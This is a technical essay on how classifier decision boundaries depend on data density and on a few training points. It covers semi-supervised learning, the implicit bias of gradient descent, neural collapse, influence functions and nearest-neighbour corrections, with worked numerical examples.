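The wrong boundary also looks correct, since it lies in an empty gap and the labels of nearby points agree. A transductive SVM without a balance constraint would choose it, because its margin is 1.05 and the correct boundary's is 1. A balance constraint would rule it out, because the wrong boundary puts every unlabelled point on the same side. In this example, low-density separation narrows the choice to two gaps, and a single labelled point determines which one the learner picks.

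In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied how neural networks overfit to wrong pseudo-labels, which they call confirmation bias. They trained a small network on two interlocking crescents with four labels per class. With plain pseudo-labels, the boundary was a straight line that did not follow the shape of the crescents.

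Part of the cause is that each training step includes few labelled images. If 500 of CIFAR-10's images have labels and each step uses 100 images, only about one image per step has a true label. Arazo and colleagues guaranteed a minimum number of labelled images in each step. They also used mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, and so discourages very confident predictions between training points. Mixup alone reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 11.4 to 7.2 per cent with 4,000 labels, but the error was still 32 per cent with 500.

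Consistency training can reinforce a wrong prediction by spreading it to altered copies of the same input, as *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) points out. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that better pseudo-labels helped more when they were supplied earlier in training.

The clearest evidence comes from the FixMatch experiments with one labelled image per class, which used ten labelled images, or 0.02 per cent of the training images. Four random choices of the ten gave accuracies between 49 and 85 per cent, while repeated runs on the same ten differed much less. Median accuracy was 78 per cent with typical images and 65 per cent with moderately typical ones. With ten outliers, accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

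### Why ordinary training leaves a margin

Supervised training has no term for density, but cross-entropy has a similar effect on labelled points. Let u now be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The penalty is ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and it pushes u upwards with strength 1/(1 + eᵘ). The strength is 0.5 on the boundary and falls to 0.007 at u = 5, but it never reaches zero, so the penalty keeps pushing u upwards even after a point is correctly classified.

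As the weights grow, the nearest points increasingly dominate the boundary's movement. If the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1, correctly classified points at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary push on it with strengths 0.27 and 0.12. If the difference has length 10, both pushes are tiny, but the nearer point's is about 22,000 times as strong. Late in training, a few points near the boundary therefore determine almost all of its remaining movement.

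Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process leads. After t steps, the weight vector is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the weight vector of the maximum-margin boundary and ρ(t) grows far more slowly than ln t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, wherever training starts. The result has several conditions:

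- **Separable data.** Some flat boundary through the origin classifies every training point correctly.
- **The right penalty.** It decreases smoothly towards zero, and its slope shrinks exponentially. Cross-entropy qualifies, but a penalty whose tail shrinks only as a power of u doesn't lead to the widest margin.
- **Gradient descent with small steps.** In experiments, momentum and random batches led to the same limit. Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, didn't.
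- **No penalty on large weights.** With a fixed amount of weight decay, the limit generally isn't the maximum-margin boundary.
- **Fixed features.** Only one layer of weights changes.

If the boundary has an offset b, the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², so the margin isn't quite the widest possible.

Many boundaries may fit the training data perfectly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that there are infinitely many if the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. Gradient descent converges to the one with the widest empty strip around it. The strip contains no labelled points, but it may contain unlabelled ones. With one labelled point per class, the maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the two points, even if that is the middle of a dense unlabelled cluster. Supervised training finds a sparse gap only when enough labelled examples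 mark its edges.

Convergence is also slow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the length of the weight vector while slowly rotating its direction. The remaining difference in direction shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, so the difference left at step 1,000 is not halved until about step 1,000,000. Real training usually stops well before the limit.

Real networks also change their features during training, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR images.

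Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, but the average loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose because the weights kept growing, which made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, and confident mistakes add more to the loss. A rising loss therefore does not by itself show that the boundary is getting worse.

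### Neural collapse

When the features can change too, training can widen the gap by moving the points as well as the boundary. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these movements in three kinds of network on seven image collections. Each collection had equally many training images per class, and training continued long after the training error had reached zero. They found four tendencies, which together they called neural collapse:

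1. The feature vectors of each class gather at their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles.
3. Each class's weight vector in the output layer points in the same direction as its mean.
4. The network predicts the class with the nearest mean.

The classes are at equal angles to each other around the overall mean, and these angles are as large as possible. Their cosine is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so two classes lie on opposite sides of the mean, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.

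The fourth tendency determines the boundary. A feature vector z is equally close to the means μ₁ and μ₂ when ‖z − μ₁‖² = ‖z − μ₂‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖z‖² gives

(μ₁ − μ₂)·z = ½(‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²)

If all the training points of each class are at its mean, the maximum-margin boundary between two classes, which is the one farthest from the points, is the hyperplane halfway between the two means and perpendicular to the line joining them. Papyan and colleagues proved this for the full arrangement with any number of classes.

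Training partly creates the gap between classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an informal version of the collapse conjecture that covers any training set with at least two different labels, including one with wrong labels. Under this conjecture, the features of a dog mislabelled "cat" would end up at the mean of the cат features. So a sparse region between the training features of two classes is much weaker support for the cluster assumption than a sparse region in data that the labels haven't shaped.

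Collapse doesn't always happen. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists parameter count, the training penalty and the optimisation among the conditions researchers have linked to it. Hui and colleagues found that the training features of VGG, an older network design, kept a noticeable spread on CIFAR-10. They point out that a network trained for less than one pass through its data won't collapse, because it never fits its training set closely. Many models trained on very large collections of internet data are trained this way.

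### Where dependence on single images can remain

A boundary halfway between two class means should hardly depend on any one image, as with the closest-centre classifier. If the classes have fully collapsed, deleting one image without retraining doesn't move the means at all.

The final position of the boundary could still depend on a few images if collapse is incomplete. Unusual images may still be some way from their mean when training stops, and they push much harder than the others. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 pushes 100 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.999.

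The feature extractor is another, and probably more important, source of this dependence. Suppose that a training set contains one photograph of a hairless cat. Retraining without it might produce almost the same arrangement of means and the same midplane between cats and dogs, but the extractor might now place new photographs of hairless cats on the dog side. The predictions for these photographs would change because their feature vectors had crossed the boundary, even though the boundary had barely moved in feature space. In input space, the boundary would have moved past the photographs.

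Neural collapse fixes the angles between the class means but not the orientation of the whole arrangement, so two equally good networks can have rotated versions of the same feature space. Comparing their boundaries in feature space would then show a large movement even if every prediction were the same. Comparing predictions or boundaries in input space avoids this problem.

The room for such changes depends on whether new images also collapse. Hui and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class means, separately for training and test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero for training images but not for test images. The same gap appeared in every combination of network and dataset they tried. Complete collapse of test images onto the correct means is implausible anyway, because their definition requires it to occur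 even with ten training images, and those ten would then be enough to produce the best possible classifier.

Papyan and colleagues found that the network increasingly followed the nearest-mean rule on test images too, assigning them to the class with the nearest training mean. The midplane therefore also describes the boundary well for new images, but these are spread around the means, and some lie close to the midplane or beyond it. A region with almost no training images can thus contain a fair number of test images.

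More training data narrows this difference. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images gathered more tightly around their means, and the training images were less collapsed at the end of training.

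## Why a few points fix the boundary's position

Suppose class A has 50 training points on a line, with a mean of 2 and the rightmost at 3.9, and class B has 50, with a mean of 8 and the leftmost at 6.1. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between 3.9 and 6.1, at 5.0. Adding an A point at 5.5 moves the boundary to 5.8, but adding one at 2 instead doesn't move it.

A boundary halfway between the class means hardly moves after either addition. The point at 5.5 raises A's mean from 2 to 2.07, which moves this boundary from 5.00 to about 5.03. Both boundaries start at the same place in the empty gap, but one moves more than 20 times as far as the other because the training methods give different weight to the points beside the gap.

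### Support vectors

The training points that fix the position of a maximum-margin boundary are its support vectors. In the example, they are the points at 3.9 and 6.1. Deleting the other 98 points would leave the boundary at 5.0.

A flat boundary in d dimensions typically has at most d + 1 support vectors, because that many points are enough to fix its orientation and position. The limit is 2 on a line and 513 in a 512-dimensional feature space, which is about 5 per cent of the 10,000 training images in two CIFAR-10 classes.

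Having few support vectors is a good sign for accuracy. According to Cortes and Vapnik, if a maximum-margin boundary separates the training points without errors, the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. The argument is to leave out one training point, train again and classify the missing point. If it wasn't a support vector, the boundary hasn't moved and the point is still on the correct side, so only support vectors can be misclassified. With 100 points on a line and two support vectors, the bound is 2 per cent, however far the boundary would move if one of the two were removed.

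The number of support vectors isn't always small. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, studied problems with so many dimensions that every training example becomes a support vector. The classifier can still predict well there, although the bound no longer guarantees anything. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that for independent features this requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the number of examples. Learned features aren't independent, but 512 dimensions and 10,000 images are a long way from that regime. (After complete neural collapse every training point is also at the margin, but only because the points of each class coincide.)

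An SVM that allows some errors depends less on an isolated point. It minimizes ½w² plus C times the total penalty for points that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side. With the A point at 5.5 in the training set, separating the classes perfectly leaves a margin of only 0.3, so w is 1/0.3 and the first term is 5.6. Keeping the old boundary at 5.0 gives a first term of 0.4 and adds a penalty of 1.5C for the misclassified point. With C = 1, the old boundary has a much smaller sum, so the boundary doesn't jump to 5.8.

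### The same effect in logistic regression

Neural networks usually train with cross-entropy, which never ignores a point completely. If the feature extractor stays fixed, the output layer for two classes is a logistic regression on the features. Let y be 0 for class A and 1 for class B, and let p be the predicted probability of B. To shorten the formulas, give every feature vector z an extra entry equal to 1, so that the offset b becomes one of the weights in w. Then

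p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·z))

For a single example, the gradient of the penalty, which measures how the penalty changes with each weight, is

(p − y)z

The curvature measures how quickly this gradient changes as the weights change. For one example it is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where zzᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in z. Regularisation adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average penalty, to discourage large weights. With n training points, the curvature of the whole objective is

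H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI

where I is the identity matrix.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive what one more point does to the weights. At the end of training, the gradient of the objective is zero. A new point adds (1/n)(p − y)z to it, so the weights have to change by some amount Δ to bring the gradient back to zero. A small change Δ alters the gradient of the old objective by about HΔ. Setting the sum to zero gives

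Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹(p − y)z

Removing a point has the same estimated effect with the opposite sign. This estimate is the point's influence on the weights.

The new point's effect on the boundary grows with its error, p − y, and shrinks as H grows. Each existing point's contribution to H is weighted by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a point on the boundary, 0.0099 for a point with p = 0.99, and about 0.001 for one with p = 0.999. A single point on the boundary therefore has as much weight as about 250 points with p = 0.999. If the region around the boundary is empty and the clusters on both sides are confidently classified, H is small and its inverse is large, so one extra point in the gap can move the boundary a long way.

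### Regularisation and wrong labels

An example shows the size of the effect. All 50 points of A are at 2, all 50 points of B are at 8, and regularisation applies to the slope of w·z but not its offset. The exact minimum gives the following boundaries.

| | Weak regularisation (λ = 0.001) | Strong regularisation (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class for the original points | 0.999 | 0.96 |
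| Boundary with the original points | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| After adding an A point at 2 | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| After adding an A point at 5.5 | 6.11 | 5.15 |
| After adding a point at 8 with the wrong label A | 5.93 | 5.22 |

With weak regularisation, the values of p(1 − p) for the 100 original points add up to 0.08. The new point at 5.5 has a value of 0.18, more than twice that total. With strong regularisation, the original points' values add up to 3.5 and the new point's value is 0.23, so the boundary moves only a seventh as far.

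Regularisation adds λ to the curvature of every weight it penalises. If it penalises all of them, the formula can't give a change longer than ‖z‖/(nλ), however empty the gap is. Regularisation also keeps the weights small, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1 and so preserves the curvature of the ordinary points. In the table, the offset is not penalised, so most of the effect of regularisation comes from keeping the other weights small.

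A mislabelled point inside a cluster pulls harder at first than a correctly labelled point in the gap. The model predicts that the mislabelled point at 8 is a B with probability almost 1, so its error is close to 1. The correctly labelled point at 5.5 has an error of 0.77 with weak regularisation and 0.63 with strong. This is why Koh and Liang find that points with a high training loss, including mislabelled ones, have a large influence.

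With weak regularisation, though, the point in the gap ends up moving the boundary further than the mislabelled point does. The model can fit the point in the gap by shifting the boundary past it and making the slope steeper. It can't fit the mislabelled point, because 50 correctly labelled points are at the same place. The mislabelled point instead flattens the slope and lowers the model's confidence in the B points from 0.999 to 0.98. This restores some of their curvature, which again makes the boundary harder to move.

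An empty gap makes the boundary sensitive to distant mislabelled points as well as to any points that fall in the gap. The points that fix a logistic boundary needn't be the closest to it.

### How accurate the influence formula is

The formula treats a finite change as if it were a tiny one. For the extra point at 5.5, it predicts a boundary of 5.17 with strong regularisation, close to the true 5.15. With weak regularisation, it predicts 9.07, which is beyond every training point, while the true boundary is 6.11. The formula leaves out the curvature the new point adds and does not account for the point's pull on the boundary weakening as the boundary approaches it.

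For removals, the usual mistake is an underestimate. The old H still includes the curvature of the point being removed, so the formula overstates the resistance. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where

h = (1/n) p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z

is the point's leverage, its own share of the curvature in the direction in which it acts. They trained logistic regressions with mild regularisation on the fixed features of networks, including features of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs. The plain formula typically underestimated the effect of removing a set of points, and the rescaled one came close to the result of training again. On a dataset of dogs and fish, the two agreed under strong regularisation but not under weak.

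Rubinstein and Hopkins also added wrongly labelled images of trucks and cars to a training set, one at a time, and estimated the effect of removing each. The plain formula again tended to underestimate this effect. A low influence score is therefore poor evidence that a boundary doesn't depend on a point, particularly when regularisation is weak.

Rescaling also has limits. With weak regularisation, the point at 5.5 has a leverage of 0.88, so the correction multiplies the estimate by about 8.5. Removing the point should move the boundary from 6.11 back to 5.00. The plain formula predicts a move only to 5.83, but the rescaled formula goes far past 5.00 because removing the point changes the curvature so much.

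*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the typical errors for logistic regression with Gaussian features. When one point is removed, the plain formula's error is proportional to d^(3/2)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. An estimate that uses the curvature without that point, as the rescaled formula does, has an error proportional to d/n². In 512 dimensions, the two rates differ by a factor of about 23. The result assumes far more examples than d² and a best weight vector of moderate length, which means the classes overlap. It doesn't cover two clusters that the model classifies confidently, with almost no points between them.

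Support vectors cause a related problem. The SVM's penalty is made of straight lines, so the formula doesn't account for how little the boundary has to move before a support vector stops affecting it. Koh and Liang found that the formula considerably overestimated the influence of single handwritten digits on an SVM. After they rounded off the corner in the penalty, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

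### Concentration in trained networks

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, extended the same reasoning to all the weights of a neural network. The removal of a training example changes the network's output for that example by approximately

v · (p − y)

where v measures how uncertain the output is, given the other data. For logistic regression, v is zᵀH⁻¹z/n. The effect is large if the model is both wrong about an example and poorly constrained there.

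Nickl and colleagues measured sensitivity as how much removing a training example changes the prediction for that same example. On three image datasets, each with a different network, most examples had extremely low sensitivity and a small fraction had most of the large values. The highly sensitive examples they displayed were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, sensitivity became increasingly concentrated in a few examples as training went on. This fits the derivation, since training makes the network more confident about most points and so reduces both their pull and their resistance. However, an isolated, mislabelled picture can score high on this measure without moving the boundary anywhere else.

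Some classifiers depend on all the training points instead of a few. Normal discriminant analysis, for example, uses every point to estimate a mean for each class and a shared spread, which determine the boundary. Efron (1975) showed that if the classes are Gaussian with the same spread, logistic regression typically needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples as discriminant analysis to reach the same accuracy. If the classes have other shapes, a boundary computed from their means can be in the wrong place however many examples there are.

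### Gaps that arise by chance

The gap between the classes discussed so far exists in the underlying density. A finite sample also contains gaps where the density has none, and a method that places boundaries in wide gaps can place one there, even though the gap doesn't separate the classes.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Low-Density Separators*, examined how well an algorithm can find the place with the lowest density from unlabelled points alone. Their proofs use a result about m points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average distance between neighbours is about 1/m, but the largest is about

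ln(m)/m

For 1,000 points, the average gap is 0.001 and the largest is about 0.0069, so a gap seven times as wide as the average is not evidence of a border between clusters.

For points on a line, the hard-margin rule places the boundary in the middle of the largest gap. The bucketing rule divides the line into k intervals of equal length and places the boundary in the middle of the one with the fewest points. With enough data, both rules place the boundary as close as required to the point of lowest density, a property called consistency, under the right conditions, including that the density is continuous and has a single lowest point.

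The hard-margin rule works because random gaps between points are wider where the density is lower. With m points, the largest gap in a region of density f is about ln(m)/(fm), so a region half as dense has gaps about twice as wide. Given enough points, the widest gap is almost certain to be near where the density is lowest.

The bucketing rule needs intervals narrow enough to locate the minimum but wide enough to average out chance variation. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the rule is consistent if the number of intervals, k, keeps growing but more slowly than √m, where m is the number of points. It is not consistent if k grows faster than m/ln(m), because empty intervals then appear even in dense regions. Their proof leaves open what happens between these two rates. With 1,000 uniform points and 20 intervals, each interval contains about 50 points, give or take 7. With 1,000 intervals,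 about 37 per cent are empty, and the rule's choice among them is meaningless.

In more than one dimension, a soft-margin rule has been proved consistent. It counts the points in a strip around each possible boundary and picks the boundary whose strip contains the fewest. The strip must narrow as the sample size m grows, but more slowly than 1/√m. The proof does not cover the rule that picks the boundary with the widest empty strip, although searching for that boundary is a common heuristic.

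Consistency doesn't say how much data is enough. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no sample size is enough for every distribution, by constructing two distributions that a sample can't tell apart:

1. The first density is constant between 0 and 1 except for a narrow V-shaped notch at 1/4, where it drops to zero. The second is its mirror image, with the notch at 3/4.
2. If the notch has width 1/N, a random point falls within either the notch or its mirror position with a probability of at most about 2/N. All m points miss both places with a probability of at least about e^(−2m/N).
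3. For any m, N can be large enough to make this probability almost 1. With 1,000 points and N = 200,000, for instance, it is 99 per cent.
4. Outside those two places the densities are identical, so a sample that misses both carries no information about which distribution produced it. Any guess is wrong half the time.
5. The correct answers are 1/2 apart. Whatever point the algorithm picks, it is at least 1/4 away from one of them.

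More data helps for any particular notch, but for any amount of data there is a narrower notch for which that amount is too little. The theorem also holds if the error is the share of inputs on which two boundaries disagree. About half of all inputs lie between the boundaries at 1/4 and 3/4, so a jump from one to the other changes the predictions for about half of all inputs.

A boundary can therefore move within one gap, as in the example with the extra point at 5.5, or jump across a whole cluster to another gap. Labels on both sides of the correct gap prevent most jumps. When labels are very scarce, a single labeled point can cause a jump, as in the example where an outlier's label spread to a cluster through wrong pseudo-labels.

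### From smoothed density to the widest margin

The dependence on a few points also varies with how finely a method looks at density. Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis (2015), in *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, propose an algorithm that estimates the density along every possible flat boundary and picks the lowest. To estimate the density, they replace each training point with a small Gaussian hill of width h. The total height of these hills along a boundary is

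(1/(nh√(2π))) Σ exp(−rᵢ²/(2h²))

where rᵢ is the distance from point i to the boundary. The calculation needs only these distances, so it avoids estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions.

The width h controls how many points matter. If two points lie at distances 1.0 and 1.1 from a boundary, the nearer one contributes 1.11 times as much as the other when h = 1, and about 36,000 times as much when h = 0.1. As h shrinks, the nearest point increasingly dominates the sum, so the boundary with the lowest estimated density becomes the one whose nearest point is farthest away. Pavlidis and colleagues proved that the minimum-density boundary converges to the maximum-margin boundary as h approaches zero, if the maximum-margin boundary is unique. The two boundaries already divide the training points in the same way at some width above zero.

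An experiment with two overlapping Gaussian clusters shows how sensitive the boundary can be to individual points. Deleting a few points created a narrow empty strip at an angle to the true sparsest boundary. With a heavily smoothed density estimate, the algorithm found a boundary close to the true one. As smoothing decreased, the boundary rotated until it followed the artificial strip. The maximum-margin boundary is the limiting case of low-density separation as smoothing approaches zero, so it is the version most sensitive to chance features of the sample.

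Pavlidis and colleagues limit how many standard deviations the boundary can be from the mean of the points, to rule out useless boundaries beyond the edge of the data. The algorithm may merely cut off a few outliers if the limit is too loose, or miss the best gap if it is too tight.

Labels can also force the boundary away from the widest gap. After the A point at 5.5 is added to the opening example, the widest gap runs from 3.9 to 5.5, and without labels the hard-margin rule would put the boundary at its midpoint, 4.7. A classifier that has to get every training label right must instead put the boundary between 5.5 and 6.1, although that gap is less than half as wide.

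### How many predictions change

In the opening example, the boundary moved by 0.8. If the density of test inputs in the gap is 0.01 per unit, this shift changes 0.8 per cent of predictions (0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008), so the error rate can change by at most 0.8 percentage points.

A lower density lets the boundary move further but leaves fewer inputs in its path. On a line, the two effects roughly cancel. Where the density is f, neighbouring training points are about 1/(nf) apart. Deleting a support vector therefore moves the edge of its class by about 1/(nf) and the maximum-margin boundary by half of that. Multiplying by f gives the share of predictions that change:

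f · 1/(2nf) = 1/(2n)

Deleting a support vector from a training set of 100 points changes about 0.5 per cent of predictions, whether the gap is sparse or dense.

Logistic regression behaves similarly if some training points lie near the boundary. Let a be the slope of w·z along the line. The factor p(1 − p) is sizeable only within a few multiples of 1/a from the boundary, and its average over the data is about f/a. One more point then changes the offset by about |p − y|a/(nf), according to the influence formula. This moves the boundary by about |p − y|/(nf) and changes a share of about |p − y|/n of the predictions, which is at most 1 per cent with 100 points.

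These estimates assume that the density is similar throughout the strip that the boundary crosses, and that test inputs have the same density as training points. Even a gap with no training points can contain test inputs. At a density of 0.01 per unit, the gap from 3.9 to 6.1 contains 2.2 per cent of all inputs, but a training sample of 100 points would leave it empty about 11 per cent of the time. The actual share of changed predictions has to be measured on test data.

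Clustering theory treats sparse boundaries as stable for the same reason. *Clustering Stability* (2010) reviews results on K-means, an algorithm that divides unlabelled points into K groups around K centres. The measure of instability is the average share of points that two clusterings, computed from different samples, assign differently. Suppose that with a probability of at least 1 − δ the boundary stays within a distance γ of its long-run position. Then

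instability ≤ 2δ + P(tube)

where P(tube) is the probability that an input lies within γ of that position. The term 2δ covers the chance that either sample produces an unusually distant boundary. If both boundaries stay inside the tube, they can disagree only about points in it. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.8 and a density of 0.01, two samples disagree on average about at most 3.6 per cent of points.

If the sample is large and there is a single best clustering, a highly unstable K-means boundary must therefore run through a dense region. The converse does not hold, because a boundary in a dense region can be stable if the centres vary only parallel to it. *Clustering Stability* describes such cases as rather artificial, however.

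Requiring a single best clustering matters more, because it prevents the boundary from jumping between gaps. For a distribution with threefold symmetry and K = 2, three clusterings are equally good. Two large samples then lead to the same clustering only a third of the time, and no amount of data removes this instability. Low density at the boundary limits the effect of small shifts within a gap, but it doesn't help when the boundary moves to a different gap.

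### When a small shift matters

The share of changed predictions is an average over test inputs, so it's reassuring only if those inputs are the ones that matter.

If the inputs change after training, the gap may fill up. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images fall between the two clusters of the old images. If the density of inputs between 5.0 and 5.8 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the same shift of the boundary changes 40 per cent of predictions instead of 0.8 per cent. This increase cannot be predicted from the training set, because very few of its points are in that region.

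A few training points can also determine a model's predictions for a rare group. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission from 127 features. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, so that 3 of the remaining 4 children had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, chosen at random, each of the 4 children left in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

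Only 4 of the 20,000 patients have a nonzero entry for being a child, so the data add at most 4 × 0.25/20,000 = 0.00005 to the loss's curvature along that feature's weight. Regularisation is therefore almost the only constraint on the weight. This has little effect on overall accuracy because children are so rare, but the 4 examples largely determine the predictions for children.

A low average also matters little to someone affected by a single decision. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) gives the example of a student who receives a poor grade from an automatic essay marker. If the grade depends on a few questionable training essays, the student has grounds to contest it, even if removing those essays would leave nearly every other grade unchanged.

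Finally, an attacker who knows roughly where the boundary is can deliberately submit an input at 5.4, where ordinary inputs hardly ever fall. Whether the classifier labels it A or B then depends on whether the training set contained the point at 5.5. The scarcity of ordinary inputs in this region doesn't protect against the attack, because the attacker chooses the input.

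## Density at the boundary in trained image networks

The arguments so far assume that the boundary lies in a sparse region, and only measurements on trained networks can show whether it does. Schneider made the most direct attempt to measure this in 2023, followed by a journal version, *Improving classifier decision boundaries and interpretability using nearest neighbors* (Schneider and Casanova, 2025). Schneider and Casanova write that the boundary's sensitivity to a few samples increases the risk of overfitting, a milder claim than the earlier "likely overfitting".

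### Projections and neighbour distances

In one of the 2023 tests, Schneider computed the mean feature vector μ₀ of a class and found the class with the closest mean, μ₁. Each feature vector z then becomes a single number, its position along the line through the two means. Up to scale, this is

t = (z − μ₀)·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

The first mean is at t = 0, the second at t = 1 and the midpoint at t = 0.5. For example, if the means are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the vector (2, 3) has t = 0.5, although it is 3 units from the line through the means.

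Schneider drew histograms of these positions for VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class formed a roughly bell-shaped hump, and confusion between the two classes occurred mainly where the histogram was low.

The histogram's height at t = 0.5 counts every vector near the midplane between the means, however far the vector is from the line joining them. If the network follows the nearest-mean rule, this height is the total density along the boundary, the quantity that Pavlidis and colleagues minimise. But the VGG-13 features came from the third-last convolutional layer, and later layers can bend the boundary, so for that network the histogram shows only that the confusion occurs between the classes.

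The other test used distances in all dimensions and covered three networks already trained on ImageNet. For each test image, Schneider found the three closest training images in feature space, calculated their mean distance from it and counted how many had its class. *MARGIN* uses the labels of 30 neighbours in a similar way, to find images that a network is likely to misclassify.

| | ResNet-34 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | MobileNetV3-Large |
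|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between distance and number of same-class neighbours | −0.35 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Mean distance for correct predictions | 3.985 | 1.434 | 3.588 |
| Mean distance for wrong predictions | 4.099 | 1.565 | 3.614 |
| Difference | 2.9% | 9.1% | 0.7% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. The squared correlations are between 0.08 and 0.24, so distance accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the number of same-class neighbours. Schneider doesn't report the spread of the distances, but the means are so close that many wrong predictions probably have nearer neighbours than many correct ones.

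These distances support the claim that errors lie in sparser places, but it is also unclear how much sparser, because that depends on how many dimensions the features effectively fill. For ResNet-34, a 2.9 per cent difference in distance means a density ratio of 1.8 in 20 dimensions, but of 1.9 million in 512.

Wrong predictions are also an imperfect stand-in for points near the boundary. In *Local Nearest Neighbour Classification with Applications to Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cannings, Berrett and Samworth found that, under some conditions, most of a nearest-neighbour classifier's excess error comes from around the best possible boundary, but otherwise most may come from the tails of the distribution. Some errors may therefore lie in sparse regions far from any boundary.

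### The neighbour correction

Schneider then used neighbours to adjust the predictions of a network that had finished training:

1. Run all the training images through the network and store their feature vectors and outputs.
2. Find the k training images whose feature vectors are closest to that of the new image.
3. Average the network's outputs for these neighbours. (The labels play no part.)
4. Compute the final scores and predict the class with the highest one:

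final score = w × own output + (1 − w) × mean output of the k neighbours

The default settings are k = 3 and w = 0.88. Suppose the network gives a new image a probability of 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", and gives the image's three neighbours probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05 for "dog". The neighbours' mean is 0.67, so the final score for "dog" is 0.88 × 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.67 = 0.503, and the prediction changes to "dog".

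If the outputs are probabilities, the correction can change a prediction only when the probabilities of the image's two leading classes differ by less than about 0.14. For ImageNet, where w = 0.94, the limit is about 0.06. The images whose predictions change are therefore a much better sample of the region near the boundary than the misclassified images are.

| | ResNet-34 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | MobileNetV3-Large |
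|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that changed | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Mean neighbour distance for these images | 4.152 | 1.663 | 3.668 |
| Accuracy before and after | 73.32%, 73.37% | 82.13%, 82.22% | 74.06%, 74.15% |
| Accuracy under attack before and after | 1.0%, 1.2% | 1.0%, 1.2% | 0.5%, 0.6% |

In all three networks, these images had more distant neighbours than the errors did. This is the best evidence in the paper that the boundary lies in a sparse region, but the way the images were selected exaggerates the difference. The correction changes a prediction only if the neighbours favour another class, and neighbours are more mixed in class where they are farther away. Comparing all nearly tied images with the rest would avoid this bias.

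The gains in accuracy are tiny. For ResNet-34, about 550 of the 50,000 test images changed class, but only 27 more were correct. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of up to 23. The other two networks gained 45 and 49 images, roughly twice what chance would typically produce. (These comparisons are approximate. Schneider names both straight-line distance and cosine similarity, which compares only directions, as the measure for ImageNet, so the two sets of figures may come from different settings.)

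With w = 0.94, the correction can change predictions only in near ties, so it couldn't fix a badly misplaced boundary. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that the boundary was already in the right place.

Gains were larger for the smaller networks that Schneider trained on CIFAR without the usual data augmentation (adding shifted or flipped copies of the images). The largest was 3.1 percentage points, for VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 with w = 0.76. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with the default settings, scrambling 32 per cent of the training labels increased the gain from 0.8 to 2.6 points. But the scrambling also lowered the network's accuracy from 81.6 to 57.7 per cent, so the correction recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

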